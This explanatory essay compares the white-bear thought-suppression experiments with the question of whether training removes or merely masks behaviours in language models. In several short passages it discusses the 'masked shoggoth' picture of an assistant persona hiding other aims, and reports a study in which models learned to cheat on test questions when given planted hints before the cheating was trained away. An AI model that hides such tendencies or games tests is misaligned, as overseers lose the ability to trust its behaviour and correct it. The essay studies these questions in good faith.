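# Thought Suppression, Ironic Rebound and Suppressed Behaviour in Language Models

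## Why compare suppressed thoughts with suppressed model behaviour?

Thought suppression is the deliberate attempt not to think of a particular thing, such as a worry, the wish for a cigarette or a lost love. In its best-known experiments, from the 1980s, the American social psychologist Daniel Wegner and three colleagues asked students to say aloud whatever came to mind for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell each time they failed. The bear comes from Dostoevsky, who raised the problem in *Winter Notes on Summer Impressions* (1863), according to the lay summary *Thought Suppression*. *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (Wegner, Schneider and colleagues, 1987) reports that the students kept thinking of the bear. When the experimenters afterwards asked them to think of it, they did so more often than students who had been asked to think of it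 from the start. To explain this, Wegner later proposed ironic process theory, which holds that the mind effortlessly monitors for the unwanted thought and so keeps it easy to bring to mind.

Developers of chatbots also try to keep certain things from appearing. For example, a company might train a chatbot not to insult people. Its training text is full of insults, and it can explain why a remark would hurt, yet it answers even abusive users politely. Anyone who knows about the white bear experiment may suspect a parallel. Perhaps the insults are still there but suppressed, and a hard enough task or a change of circumstances would bring out more of them than if the company had never trained the chatbot to avoid them.

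### How a language model gets its behaviour

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score *s* for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, so that the token *w* comes next with probability

P(*w*) = exp(*s*<sub>*w*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*v*</sub> exp(*s*<sub>*v*</sub>),

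where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. After "You are such a", the token "good" might get a probability of 0.1 and "fool" 0.02. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. An exponential is never zero, so even a very polite model gives "fool" some tiny probability. A claim that training has removed a behaviour therefore has to mean something other than a probability of exactly zero.

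The scores depend on the model's weights, often billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a particular text. To find out whether a concept is present in them, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of the activations into a figure between 0 and 1. A high figure means that information about the concept can be recovered from the activations, but it does not establish that the model uses that information. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) acknowledges this limit for its own probes.

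Language models are first pretrained to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the result to an author who can write many different characters. A pretrained model is not yet a good assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model with only pretraining names George W. Bush, then drifts to senators, executive orders and the legal protection of plant varieties. The model with further training names Bush, gives the dates of both terms and stops.

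That further training is called post-training, and two of its methods matter here. One is imitation, in which developers supply conversations with good answers and adjust the weights to make the tokens of those answers more probable. The examples for the polite chatbot need not contain any insults. The probabilities at each step add up to 1, so making calm words more probable makes other words less probable overall.

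The other method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then produces answers for that second model to score. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises the training as raising the probability of preferred answers and lowering that of disfavoured ones. Lambert points out that this also gives the model negative feedback, since an insulting answer can appear in training and be ranked below another.

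Neither procedure includes a step that finds the tendency to insult and deletes it. Both change the weights until the outputs improve, and many arrangements of weights would give polite outputs. Some developers think post-training mostly draws out what the model learned in pretraining, though Marks and colleagues say it is very poorly understood how far this is true. If it is largely true, the material for a rude character is still in the weights, and the polite one has become the default. Marks and colleagues also suggest that a model trained never to produce sexual content may resemble a simulation with a content filter on its output. In a more sinister picture, the "masked shoggoth", the assistant is a mask worn by an alien creature with its own aims. A forum post on the paper by Marks and colleagues raises this worry in its title, *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*.

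Anthropic has raised a version of this concern about its own chatbot, Claude. According to the company's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), training a model to suppress emotional expression may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to mask them. In *Claude's Constitution*, the company's statement of how Claude should behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say that they want to avoid Claude masking or suppressing internal states it might have, and that values merely imposed from outside seem likely to be brittle. These are expectations, and they don't show that suppression backfires.

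### The argument by analogy

Set out in steps, the reasoning from the white bear to the chatbot runs as follows.

1. When people suppress a thought, the thought stays active and is prone to return.
2. Training a model to avoid something suppresses the tendency and does not remove it.
3. The mechanism that makes suppression backfire in people also works in the model.
4. So trained avoidance should backfire, either under load or on release.

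Load here means cognitive load, which is anything that takes up mental capacity during a task, such as time pressure or having to remember a number. Release means the end of suppression.

The claim about people rests on the white-bear experiments and their successors. In a separate line of research, people practise stopping a particular memory many times, and the experimenter then tests whether they can still recall it. *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression* reviews this research. These studies are relevant to the analogy because training repeats its corrections over many examples, which looks more like long practice than like a single five-minute attempt to suppress a thought.

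Whether training suppresses a behaviour or removes it depends on what changes inside the model. Researchers can compare activations and weights before and after training, or train the model further and see how readily the old behaviour returns. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach and treats the question as an engineering problem, in which a developer has trained against a bad behaviour and needs to know whether the fix will survive the next round of training.

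A shared mechanism is the hardest part of the comparison to support, and some authors assume it too quickly. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) applies Wegner's theory directly to language models, arguing that a model told not to reveal an answer probably has to keep a representation of it to check each new token against. Experiments on prompted models can test this claim. Similar behaviour alone is not enough to show a shared mechanism, since a chatbot might start insulting people again simply because later training overwrote its politeness, even if it never monitored its output for insults.

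Testing the conclusion directly means putting a trained model under load, or training it further, and counting how often the suppressed behaviour occurs. These tests are needed even if the first two premises are true. A tendency that training has only suppressed may return, or it may stay suppressed for as long as anyone uses the model. Those premises don't imply that it will return stronger than it would have been without the training, so the claim that suppression will "backfire" depends entirely on the shared mechanism.

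### Two effects under one name

"Under load or on release" joins two predictions that popular accounts usually merge into the saying that trying not to think of something makes you think of it more. Researchers call the thought, word or behaviour to be avoided the target. Immediate enhancement is a rise in target thoughts, or easier access to them, while the person is still suppressing them. Rebound is a rise after suppression has ended. Wegner and colleagues already wrote of immediate and delayed tendencies, and Wegner (2009) distinguished the return of thoughts during suppression from their rebound afterwards.

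In ironic process theory, only immediate enhancement depends on cognitive load. According to Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, the theory predicts that people can keep the thought away when they have spare capacity but not when they are under load, and that rebound follows in either case. *Backfired?*, a review, likewise lists cognitive load among the influences on immediate enhancement and gives a different list for rebound.

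The comparison group also matters. Many experiments use a concentration control, a group told to think of the target. With this control, immediate enhancement means that people trying not to think of a bear think of it more than people trying to think of it, which is a demanding standard. Ramnauth and Scassellati apply the same standard to models. They would count a result as a true white-bear effect only if a probe detected a concept more strongly when the model was told to avoid it than when the model was asked for it.

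Writing on AI has inherited the habit of using "rebound" for immediate enhancement as well. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) uses "ironic rebound" to mean that a forbidden word becomes more likely after an instruction not to mention it. The instruction still applies then, so the counterpart in people is immediate enhancement. In the polite chatbot, immediate enhancement would correspond to insults that slip out during a long, difficult task, and rebound to insults that multiply after later training has undone the politeness. Evidence about load tests for immediate enhancement but doesn't settle whether rebound occurs.

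### Instructed and trained avoidance

A model can avoid something for two reasons. In instructed avoidance, its prompt tells it to. Ramnauth and Scassellati give the example of a model asked to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. The model may never write the word but still describe chopping and cutting boards, so knives may still be represented in its activations. In trained avoidance, the model avoids the target because training has changed its weights, and nothing in the prompt mentions it. One example is a chatbot that does not insult people. Another comes from He and colleagues, who taught some models to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a planted hint, and then trained the cheating away.

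Instructed avoidance looks more like the white-bear experiment, since someone names the target and forbids it at the same time. But an instruction about knives also puts the word "knives" into the text the model is processing, so the concept may show up in the activations merely because the word is there. With trained avoidance, a message can be hostile without mentioning insults, so a raised probe reading would need some other explanation.

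The two forms of avoidance also end differently. An instruction stops applying when someone deletes it from the prompt or countermands it, while trained avoidance lasts until someone changes the weights again. The nearest equivalent to withdrawing an instruction is more training, and He and colleagues use two kinds: training on the data that produced the bad behaviour, and training on unrelated, ordinary reasoning problems. Deployed chatbots often combine prompt rules with trained avoidance, and a result about one does not automatically hold for the other.

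### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a company has two copies of one chatbot, each of which insults hostile users in 200 of every 1,000 replies. It trains only copy A to avoid insults. Later it makes the same change to both copies, such as giving them a heavier workload or training them on film scripts. Copy B's insult rate stays the same. The table gives invented figures for what might happen to copy A.

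| Outcome | Copy A's insults before the change | Copy A's insults after the change | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 2 | 2 | The tendency has gone |
| Stable avoidance | 2 | 2 | The tendency remains, but the avoidance holds |
| Weakened avoidance | 2 | 120 | The avoidance has partly given way |
| Ironic increase | 2 | 260 | Copy A now insults more than copy B |

Removing a tendency and stably avoiding it produce the same outward behaviour. One way to tell them apart is to train copy A on a few insulting replies. If the tendency is gone, copy A should need about as many examples to pick up the habit as a chatbot that never had it. It should need far fewer if the tendency remains. A probe is of limited use because any chatbot that can recognise an insult has to represent insults somehow, whether or not it tends to produce them.

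A study needs a copy B to distinguish weakened avoidance from ironic increase. If insults jump from 2 to 120, the company is still better off than if it had done nothing, although the jump is alarming and a headline might well call it a backfire. Even a full return to 200 would count as weakened avoidance. Only a figure above 200 would be the ironic increase that the white-bear analogy predicts.

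### Measuring a difference

Two groups will nearly always differ somewhat by chance. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. If 260 of one copy's 1,000 replies contain insults and 200 of the other's do, the gap is 6 percentage points, with an interval from roughly 2 to 10. With the same rates but only 100 replies from each copy, the interval would run from about −6 to 18, which includes zero, so the data would be compatible with no difference.

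Psychologists often express the difference between two group averages as *d*, which is that difference divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary). If suppressors ring the bell 12 times on average, a comparison group rings it 10 times and the standard deviation is 4, then *d* is 0.5. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

A meta-analysis averages such figures from many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. *Forgetting as a consequence of retrieval suppression*, for instance, draws on 500 effects from 120 studies. The average depends on which studies are included. If an effect occurs only under load, pooling experiments with and without load can make it undetectable.

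## What did the white-bear experiments find?

Dostoevsky's bear comes from an argument about brotherly love in *Winter Notes on Summer Impressions*, in a chapter on the French bourgeoisie. He writes that true brotherhood requires people to sacrifice themselves for everyone else without any thought of gain. Trying to avoid that thought is like trying not to think of a polar bear: "the cursed thing will come to mind every minute". He concludes that people cannot create such love by effort and that it must already be in their nature.

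This passage gave Wegner the idea for his research, according to Maria Konnikova in Scientific American's *What Do Polar Bears and Social Faux Pas Have in Common?* In their 1987 paper, Wegner and colleagues instead repeat a story in which the young Dostoevsky challenges his brother not to think of a white bear, leaving the brother perplexed for a long time. They also cite indirect evidence that suppression is difficult. For example, information still influences jurors who have been told to disregard it, and dieting often leads to overeating. They designed their experiments to observe thought suppression as it happened.

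### Thinking aloud with a bell

In the first experiment, 34 undergraduates at Trinity University in Texas took part for extra course credit. Each sat alone and spoke into a tape recorder for five minutes, saying whatever came to mind without having to explain or justify it. After this practice period, the experimenter told a randomly chosen half of the students to keep talking for another five minutes but try not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they said "white bear" or the bear came to mind. For a final five minutes, they had to try to think of a white bear, still ringing the bell each time.

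The other 17 students did the two tasks in the opposite order. Their first task served as the control, measuring how often people think of the bear on request when they have not suppressed it beforehand. Coders used the tapes to count bell rings that coincided with a spoken mention of the bear, rings without a mention, and mentions without a ring. The table gives the average per student.

| Group | Task, in order | Ring with mention | Ring only | Mention only | Total |
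|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress-first | Try not to think of the bear | 1.36 | 4.71 | 0.23 | 6.30 |
| Suppress-first | Try to think of the bear | 8.00 | 7.71 | 6.35 | 22.06 |
| Think-first | Try to think of the bear | 6.96 | 4.86 | 4.56 | 16.38 |
| Think-first | Try not to think of the bear | 2.75 | 4.09 | 0.43 | 7.27 |

No student suppressed the thought completely for long. Across both groups, students trying not to think of the bear thought of it an average of 6.78 times in five minutes, or once every 44 seconds, close to Dostoevsky's estimate. Students trying to think of it did so an average of 19.22 times, so suppression worked to a considerable extent. Compared with this concentration control, suppression did not immediately increase thoughts of the bear.

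The suppress-first group did show a rebound, however. When they had to think of the bear, they did so about a third more often than the think-first group (22.06 times against 16.38). The paper reports F(1, 32) = 5.05, p < .05. F compares the difference between groups with the variation among people within them, and p is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work. The F value implies an effect size (*d*) of roughly 0.8, which is large, but with 17 people in each group the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.5, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

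Students usually rang the bell less often as a five-minute period went on, presumably because they got bored or tired. The exception was the suppress-first group, who rang it more often from minute to minute during the period when they were thinking of the bear.

The tapes also suggest how suppression failed. Many students found the task puzzling and soon announced that they would think of something else. They could generally avoid thinking about the bear while they were talking about another subject, but it nearly always came back to mind when they finished a sentence or a thought and fell silent.

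### Why not reactance or self-perception?

Wegner and colleagues considered two existing theories that might explain the rebound. One was reactance, the tendency to want something more because someone has restricted one's freedom to have it. A ban on thinking about bears might make students want to think about them more, and they would then do so once the ban was over.

The experimenters argued against reactance as the cause of the rebound because an order to think of a bear restricts freedom too. If reactance were the cause, students who began with that order should have avoided the bear especially well when later told to suppress it, and the effect should have been about as large as the rebound. They instead thought of the bear slightly more during suppression than the suppress-first group did (7.27 times against 6.30). The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that a ban provokes no more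 resistance than an order, and the experimenters did not measure resistance. Reactance remains possible if people particularly dislike bans.

According to self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. A student who keeps thinking of white bears despite the ban might conclude that bears are enjoyable to think about, and so think of them more later. If so, the students who failed most often at suppression should have rebounded most. Wegner and colleagues rejected this explanation because the suppress-first group's counts in the two periods were almost uncorrelated (r = −.10). But the group had only 17 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.55 to .40, so a moderate positive correlation is still possible.

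In the think-first group the same correlation was .55, meaning that students who often thought of the bear in one period tended to do so in the other. Wegner and colleagues took the difference between the groups as further evidence of rebound, reasoning that successful suppression had prepared people to think of the bear later. They report that the two correlations differ at p < .01, but a standard test for comparing correlations from separate groups gives a p of about .06, so this evidence is weaker than it looks in the paper.

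### How distracters become reminders

Wegner and colleagues proposed that suppression is difficult because of negative cueing. The instruction not to think of a white bear doesn't specify what to think about instead. A student might choose the light switch, but it isn't very interesting, so the student's attention soon drifts. The student then checks what the task was, remembers the bear and has to find another distracter, which starts the cycle again.

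The rebound would come from associations the student forms while suppressing the thought. Each distracter becomes slightly associated with the bear because the student is using it to avoid thinking of the bear. After five minutes, the light switch, the rest of the room and the student's plans for the evening may all be reminders, so thoughts of a white bear come easily when the experimenter asks for them. A student who starts by thinking of the bear forms few new associations, because that task leads to zoos, the North Pole and big black noses, which were already associated with bears.

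In 1987 Wegner and colleagues expected these associations to be weak and to form without conscious effort. Wenzlaff, Klein and Wegner gave a stronger reason to expect them in *The Role of Thought Suppression in the Bonding of Thought and Mood* (1991). People choose each new distracter just after failing to suppress the thought of the bear, while it is still on their mind, so their attention repeatedly alternates between the two. Distracters are also hard to avoid because, as Wegner and Schneider point out in *Mental Control* (1989), people cannot move their attention away from one thing without moving it towards another.

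Negative cueing therefore requires learning during suppression. A language model could form such associations during training, or perhaps temporarily through the text of a conversation, but ordinary use would have no lasting effect on the model because its weights stay fixed. Wegner's later ironic process theory instead relies on continued monitoring for the unwanted thought.

If reminders cause the rebound, people with fewer reminders should rebound less. One way to reduce reminders is to use the same distracter every time, so the bear becomes associated with one object instead of everything in the room. Another is to suppress the thought in one place and then go somewhere else, leaving the reminders behind. Wegner and colleagues suggested this might be why people sometimes feel relief from old worries when they travel.

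### The red Volkswagen

The second experiment tested the prediction about a single distracter. It repeated the two original conditions and added a group that suppressed thoughts of the bear first and was told to try to think of a red Volkswagen if the bear came to mind. The experimenters did not mention the car again. They had usable recordings from 49 students, and this time they also measured how many seconds each student spent talking about the bear.

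| Group | Bear thoughts while suppressing | Seconds | Bear thoughts while trying to think of it | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-first (15 students) | 4.13 | 9.07 | 15.47 | 64.87 |
| Suppress-first (17) | 9.17 | 7.71 | 34.05 | 115.53 |
| Suppress-first with Volkswagen (17) | 5.94 | 9.24 | 21.00 | 65.18 |

The rebound appeared again and was larger than before. When asked to think of the bear, the suppress-first group did so an average of 34.05 times, compared with 15.47 in the think-first group. The Volkswagen group averaged 21.00, significantly fewer than the suppress-first group. The overall difference among the three groups was significant for the number of thoughts (F(2, 46) = 4.62, p < .02). The durations showed a similar pattern, but the difference fell just short of significance at the .05 level (F(2, 46) = 3.01, p < .06).

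Thinking of the Volkswagen did not reliably help students suppress the thought of the bear. Students in that group still thought of the bear more than once a minute while trying not to, and the difference between their 5.94 thoughts and the other suppressors' 9.17 could easily be due to chance. So a single distracter may prevent a later rebound even if it does little to keep the thought away at the time.

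However, the suppress-first group also reported significantly more thoughts of the bear during suppression than the think-first group (9.17 against 4.13), which had not happened in the first experiment. Wegner and colleagues acknowledged that these students may have been more inclined to report their thoughts. In all three groups, students reported on average between 3.5 and 3.8 times as many thoughts of the bear when trying to think of it as when trying not to. This is roughly what one would expect if the groups differed only in how readily they reported thoughts. In the first experiment, by contrast, the ratio was 3.5 for the suppress-first group and 2.3 for the think-first group.

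Wegner and colleagues answered that the suppress-first group spent the least time of any group on the bear during suppression, at 7.71 seconds, but later spent by far the most. This is a good reply, but it relies on the durations, for which the evidence of a rebound was weaker.

Negative cueing also implies that the students who used the Volkswagen most should have rebounded least. Instead, after Wegner and colleagues controlled for how often students had thought of the bear during suppression, those who mentioned the car more tended to think of the bear more later, with a correlation of .33. In a group of 17 this could well be chance, and Wegner and colleagues leave open whether it counts against the theory.

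### A change of scene

Wegner and three colleagues tested the other prediction with slide shows, in a study that Wenzlaff and colleagues summarise. People suppressed a thought while watching slides on one theme, such as classroom scenes. The thought did not rebound when they then had to think of it while watching slides on a different theme, such as household appliances, but it rebounded strongly when the original theme returned.

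Wenzlaff and colleagues varied mood instead of scenery. They had 112 students write down their thoughts for nine minutes while either suppressing thoughts of a white bear or thinking of it, and tick the margin whenever it came to mind. Meanwhile, they played music to put the students in a good or bad mood, such as a jazz version of a Brandenburg concerto or a sombre passage from Prokofiev's *Alexander Nevsky*. After 15 minutes of anagrams, everyone had to think of the bear for nine minutes, with music for either the same mood as before or the opposite one. The rebound was especially strong in students who had first suppressed the bear and were in the same mood both times.

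The written reports show why mood might have this effect. When students were trying not to think of the bear, the thoughts they wrote down just before and after a thought of the bear tended to match the music, with more negative thoughts during the sombre pieces. Mood made less difference to these neighbouring thoughts in students who were trying to think of the bear. This suggests that suppressors distracted themselves with whatever thoughts their mood made available, and that the same mood later brought back both those thoughts and the bear.

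The slide and music experiments are better evidence for negative cueing than the Volkswagen experiment. Telling people to think of a car changes what they do during suppression, so it could reduce the rebound for several reasons. When the slides or music change only afterwards, people have already suppressed the thought under the same conditions, and only the available reminders differ.

### What the design leaves open

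All of these results depend on people's reports of their own thoughts. In the first experiment, the suppress-first group reported three quarters of their bear thoughts during suppression by ringing the bell without mentioning the bear, and nobody else could check these reports. Wegner and colleagues mention a follow-up in which students were less likely to report the bear during suppression if they had not practised thinking aloud beforehand. Perhaps people have to feel comfortable with the procedure before they admit to failing, so the figure of more than once a minute may depend on the practice period. Self-reporting is less of a problem for the rebound, because spoken mentions of the bear rose as well as silent rings.

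Neither of the 1987 experiments included a group that was free to think of anything, so they don't show how often students who had just heard about the bear would have thought of it if they weren't trying to suppress it. The students' thoughts of the bear during suppression therefore show that suppression is imperfect, but not whether it backfires.

The rebound comparison has a different weakness. The suppress-first group tried to think of the bear after five minutes' experience with the bell and the bear, while the think-first group did so straight after practice. Wenzlaff and colleagues removed this difference by having everyone think of the bear in the final period. But their comparison group had already spent nine minutes thinking about bears by then, and may have been running out of things to say.

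After the suppression period, students were told to try to think of the bear, although Scientific American describes them as free to think of it all they wanted. The rebound therefore measures how often people think of something when asked to. Wegner and colleagues speculated that repeated cycles of suppression and rebound might lead to obsession or addiction, but they did not test a second cycle, or whether thoughts of the bear return after suppression when students aren't asked to think of it.

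The closest equivalent for the polite chatbot would be to undo its training and then ask it for insults. If it produced insults without being asked, that would correspond to a different effect, which the 1987 experiments did not look for in people.

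## Why would trying not to think of something bring it to mind?

Negative cueing explains rebound through the reminders that people build up during suppression, but it does less to explain why suppression fails in the first place. As Wallaert, Ward and Mann point out in *Taming the white bear* (2023), people often fail almost as soon as they begin, so part of the explanation cannot depend on earlier failures. In *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994), Wegner proposed that people trying to avoid a thought have to check whether they are succeeding, and that the checking itself makes the thought more likely to occur.

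### Distracting and checking

According to the theory, a person who decides not to think of a white bear starts two mental searches. The operating process searches for thoughts that fit the intended state of mind, here anything other than the bear. The monitoring process searches for thoughts of the bear, to check whether the operating process is needed.

In *Why the Mind Wanders*, Wegner describes the operating process as conscious and effortful, so other demands on attention can easily interrupt it. The monitoring process is unconscious, takes little effort and continues for as long as the person intends to suppress the thought. It scans material from memory and the senses that has not yet reached consciousness. When it finds a sign of the bear, it restarts the operating process, and the person looks for another distraction.

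Searching for something also makes it easier to bring to mind. Psychologists call this priming. For example, people recognise the word "nurse" faster after reading "doctor". The monitoring process primes the thought of the bear by searching for it.

Like a thermostat, this system has one part that acts and another that checks. But in this theory, checking pushes the mind towards the state the person wants to avoid, whereas a thermometer does not heat the room. Wegner's *How to Think, Say, or Do Precisely the Worst Thing* similarly describes the monitor as an active search, unlike the passive monitors in most theories of control systems.

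When people have mental capacity to spare, the operating process fills their minds with other things and the priming does little harm. Cognitive load weakens the operating process but barely affects the monitoring process, so the bear comes to mind more easily. Stress, distraction and hurry can act as load, according to *When the Antidote is the Poison*, a shorter statement of the theory from 1997.

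The theory also covers concentration. Someone trying to think of a bear has to monitor for everything else, such as lunch or noises in the next room, so mental load should make these distractions more accessible. Wegner expected the effect to be weaker than in suppression, because the priming is spread over countless possible distractions instead of falling on a single target.

The theory explains rebound less well. Niczyporuk explains in *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (2025) that monitoring has kept the target accessible, so it returns once people stop trying to avoid it. But Wegner holds that both processes stop when people no longer intend to control their thoughts. Explaining rebound therefore requires a further assumption, either that the priming outlasts the monitoring or that people keep monitoring for a while after the experimenter lifts the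 ban.

### A worked example

Some invented figures illustrate what each process contributes. Suppose a person who isn't suppressing anything thinks of a white bear 10 times in a given period. During suppression, monitoring makes the thought more active, so it would come up 14 times if nothing stopped it. With full capacity, the operating process screens out 70% of these thoughts, leaving 4.2. Under load it screens out only 20%, leaving 11.2. The table compares these results with those for a person who has an operating process but no monitoring process, assuming that load has no effect on people who aren't suppressing.

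| | Bear thoughts with full capacity | Bear thoughts under load |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 10 | 10 |
| Operating process only | 3 | 8 |
| Operating and monitoring processes | 4.2 | 11.2 |

In general, if monitoring multiplies the target's activity by *m* and the operating process screens out a share *s*, the number of bear thoughts is

10 × *m* × (1 − *s*).

The count exceeds 10 only if *m*(1 − *s*) is greater than 1. When *m* is 1.4, suppression does more harm than good only if the operating process screens out less than about 29%. Without monitoring, *m* is 1, and the count cannot exceed 10 even if the operating process fails completely. Failure of the operating process alone can therefore weaken avoidance, but an ironic increase also requires a monitor that makes the target more active.

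An ironic increase also happens only if cognitive load doesn't weaken the monitor. If load halved the effect of monitoring in this example, the thought of the bear would come up 12 times and get through 9.6 times, which is still slightly less often than without suppression.

Load multiplies the number of thoughts by about 2.7 whether or not there is a monitor, so comparing suppressors under load with suppressors without load cannot show that monitoring exists. The informative comparison is between people who are suppressing a thought and people who aren't, with both groups under the same load.

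### Saying the forbidden word

Wegner and Erber tested the theory's predictions about load in *The Hyperaccessibility of Suppressed Thoughts* (1992). In the first experiment, they gave people a target word such as "house" and asked them either to concentrate on it or to avoid thinking of it. Participants then responded to prompts with an associated word. Some prompts were related to the target, such as "home", and others were not, such as "adult". To impose load, they made some people respond under time pressure.

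People who were trying not to think of a word often answered related prompts with that word when they were under time pressure. They did so more often than people who were suppressing the word with more time to answer, and more often than people who were concentrating on the word under the same time pressure.

If hurry only weakened people's efforts, suppressors would say "house" more often and concentrators less often, and both would approach the rate of people with no instructions. That would not explain why hurried suppressors said "house" more often than hurried concentrators. Wegner attributes the result to changes in both groups, since load also makes concentrators more sensitive to everything other than "house". The result therefore supports the idea of monitoring, but it doesn't show whether hurried suppressors say "house" more often than people who are free to think of anything.

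The second experiment used a version of the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word while trying to ignore its meaning. They take slightly longer when the meaning comes readily to mind. People who were suppressing "house" while holding a number in mind were slower to name the colour of "house" than of unrelated words or the related word "home". People suppressing the word under a lower memory load showed no such difference, and neither did people who were concentrating on it.

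Colour naming avoids a weakness of the white-bear experiments because it doesn't rely on people admitting that they have had a thought. But a word can be easy to bring to mind without coming to mind. Niczyporuk notes that researchers who compare objective measures of accessibility with people's reports of their thoughts don't consistently find the expected relationship. The experiment is therefore evidence of immediate enhancement in the sense of easier access, but not necessarily of more frequent thoughts.

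### Moods, memories and sexist remarks

Wegner, Erber and Zanakos extended the research to emotions in *Ironic processes in the mental control of mood and mood-related thought* (1993). They asked people to reminisce about a happy or sad event. They told some to put themselves in a good mood and some in a bad mood, and gave others no instructions about mood. Those who tried to control their mood succeeded unless they had to rehearse a nine-digit number at the same time, in which case they reported that their mood had changed in the opposite direction to the one they intended.

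In a second experiment, people wrote about a personal success or failure for five minutes, then spent another five minutes either thinking about it or trying not to. While they continued, words appeared on a screen in red or blue, and they pressed a key to indicate the colour. Before each word they saw a number with two or five digits, which they had to remember and then say aloud. The target word, "success" or "failure", appeared 8 times among 64 unrelated words.

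When suppressors had to remember a five-digit number, the target word was more accessible to them. Concentrators showed the reverse, responding more slowly to unrelated words than to the target. Wegner argues that they had not simply forgotten their instructions, since forgetting would have made the two kinds of word equally distracting. The 1992 colour-naming experiment had not found this ironic effect of concentration. The average response times all lay between roughly 450 and 520 milliseconds, so these effects were less than a tenth of a second.

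Wegner, Erber and Bowman later studied a behaviour closer to the polite chatbot's insults. They asked people to complete sentences such as "Women who go out with lots of men are ...". An egalitarian answer might be "popular" and a sexist one "cheap". They encouraged one group to try not to be sexist and gave another group no such instruction. People had to complete some sentences immediately and had up to ten seconds for others.

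Compared with people given no instruction, those told not to be sexist gave substantially fewer sexist answers when they had time, but significantly more when they had to answer immediately. Wegner reports that this happened to men and women alike, whether or not they held sexist attitudes.

The comparison group faced the same time pressure without trying to avoid anything, so this is an ironic increase, which a simple failure to suppress cannot explain. But the instruction also mentioned sexism, which could have brought sexist answers to mind without any monitoring. People with time could then have rejected those answers, while people in a hurry could have given them. Another group that was told about sexism but not asked to avoid it would have helped separate the two explanations.

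By 2009 researchers had found similar effects in speech and movement. In one experiment, speakers described a triangle to a listener who could not see a second, larger one. Speakers who had to keep the larger triangle secret were more likely to give it away by calling the one they were describing "small". People trying to stop a hand-held pendulum from swinging in a particular direction often made it swing that way, especially while counting backwards from 1,000 in threes. Golfers told not to overshoot a putt overshot more often under mental load. In the same article, Wegner acknowledges that ironic effects are often small, that experimenters often have to impose artificial load to produce them, and that people probably succeed at mental control far more often than they make ironic errors.

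These experiments provide evidence of the monitoring process only through its effects. For more direct evidence, Wegner pointed to an electrical signal in the brain that accompanies mistakes in reaction-time tasks. It begins shortly after the muscles start to make the wrong movement, peaks about a tenth of a second later and is stronger when people try to be accurate. This suggests that the brain has a system for detecting errors, as the theory requires. It doesn't show that looking for an error makes the error more likely, and Wegner noted that nobody had yet done brain research specifically to test the theory.

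### Rival explanations

Other theories explain some of the same results without a monitor that primes its target. Which theory is right affects the comparison with language models. A model might, for instance, check its output for a forbidden word without having any desire for freedom that a ban could provoke. The table lists the main theories, each with a prediction that helps distinguish it from the others.

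| Explanation | Why the thought returns | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ironic process theory | Monitoring primes the target | Load undermines suppression even when people choose freely to suppress |
| Reactance | A ban makes people want to think of the target | Permission to think of the target reduces failures |
| Goal interruption | The goal of suppressing the target remains unfinished | The thought stops returning when people feel that they have finished the task |
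| Motivational inference | People notice that suppression is difficult and conclude that they want to think of the target | The thought doesn't return if people can blame the difficulty on something else |

In 1987, Wegner and colleagues dismissed reactance as an explanation, on the assumption that a ban provokes no more resistance than an order to do something. Wallaert and colleagues report a pilot study that challenges this assumption. The experimenters gave 181 students candy and told some of them not to eat it. These students rated the restriction of their freedom at 6.81 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.80 for students given no instruction. Students who had to eat the candy rated the restriction of their freedom to eat other things at 4.28, about the same as the 4.39 in a comparison group.

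In their main experiment, 108 students wrote down their thoughts for five minutes while remembering a number, and made a tick whenever they thought of a white bear. The number had one digit for some students and nine for others. The experimenters told one group to try not to think of a white bear. They gave another group the same instruction but added "but of course if you need to, feel free".

Under the standard instruction, the longer number nearly doubled the average count of bear thoughts, from 3.19 to 6.00. In the group with permission, the average rose only from 2.77 to 3.19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under high load, the group with permission had far fewer bear thoughts (*d* = 0.84), though the evidence that permission changed the effect of load is modest (p = .040).

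Wallaert and colleagues suggest this happens because load narrows attention to the strongest pressure, which, under a strict ban, is the desire to think of the bear. Permission weakens that desire and frees some attention for avoiding the thought. The instruction may also have affected how readily the students ticked the margin, but permission would probably make them more willing to admit to a bear thought, which would work against the result.

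A defender of ironic process theory can reply that people who have permission to fail may not try as hard, and so may monitor less. When Wallaert and colleagues asked 40 other students how hard they had tried, ratings were almost identical under the two instructions, but in a larger sample of 339, students with permission reported less effort (4.53 against 5.23 on a nine-point scale). Wallaert and colleagues answer that these students were still making an effort and may have needed less because suppression was easier for them. But Wegner had already suggested that relaxing excessive efforts at control might reduce ironic effects, so his theory doesn't clearly predict that permission would make no difference.

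Self-chosen suppression would be a better test. Wallaert and colleagues predict that people can suppress a thought under cognitive load if doing so serves their own goals, because nobody is restricting their freedom. Under ironic process theory, load should disrupt suppression no matter who chose the goal.

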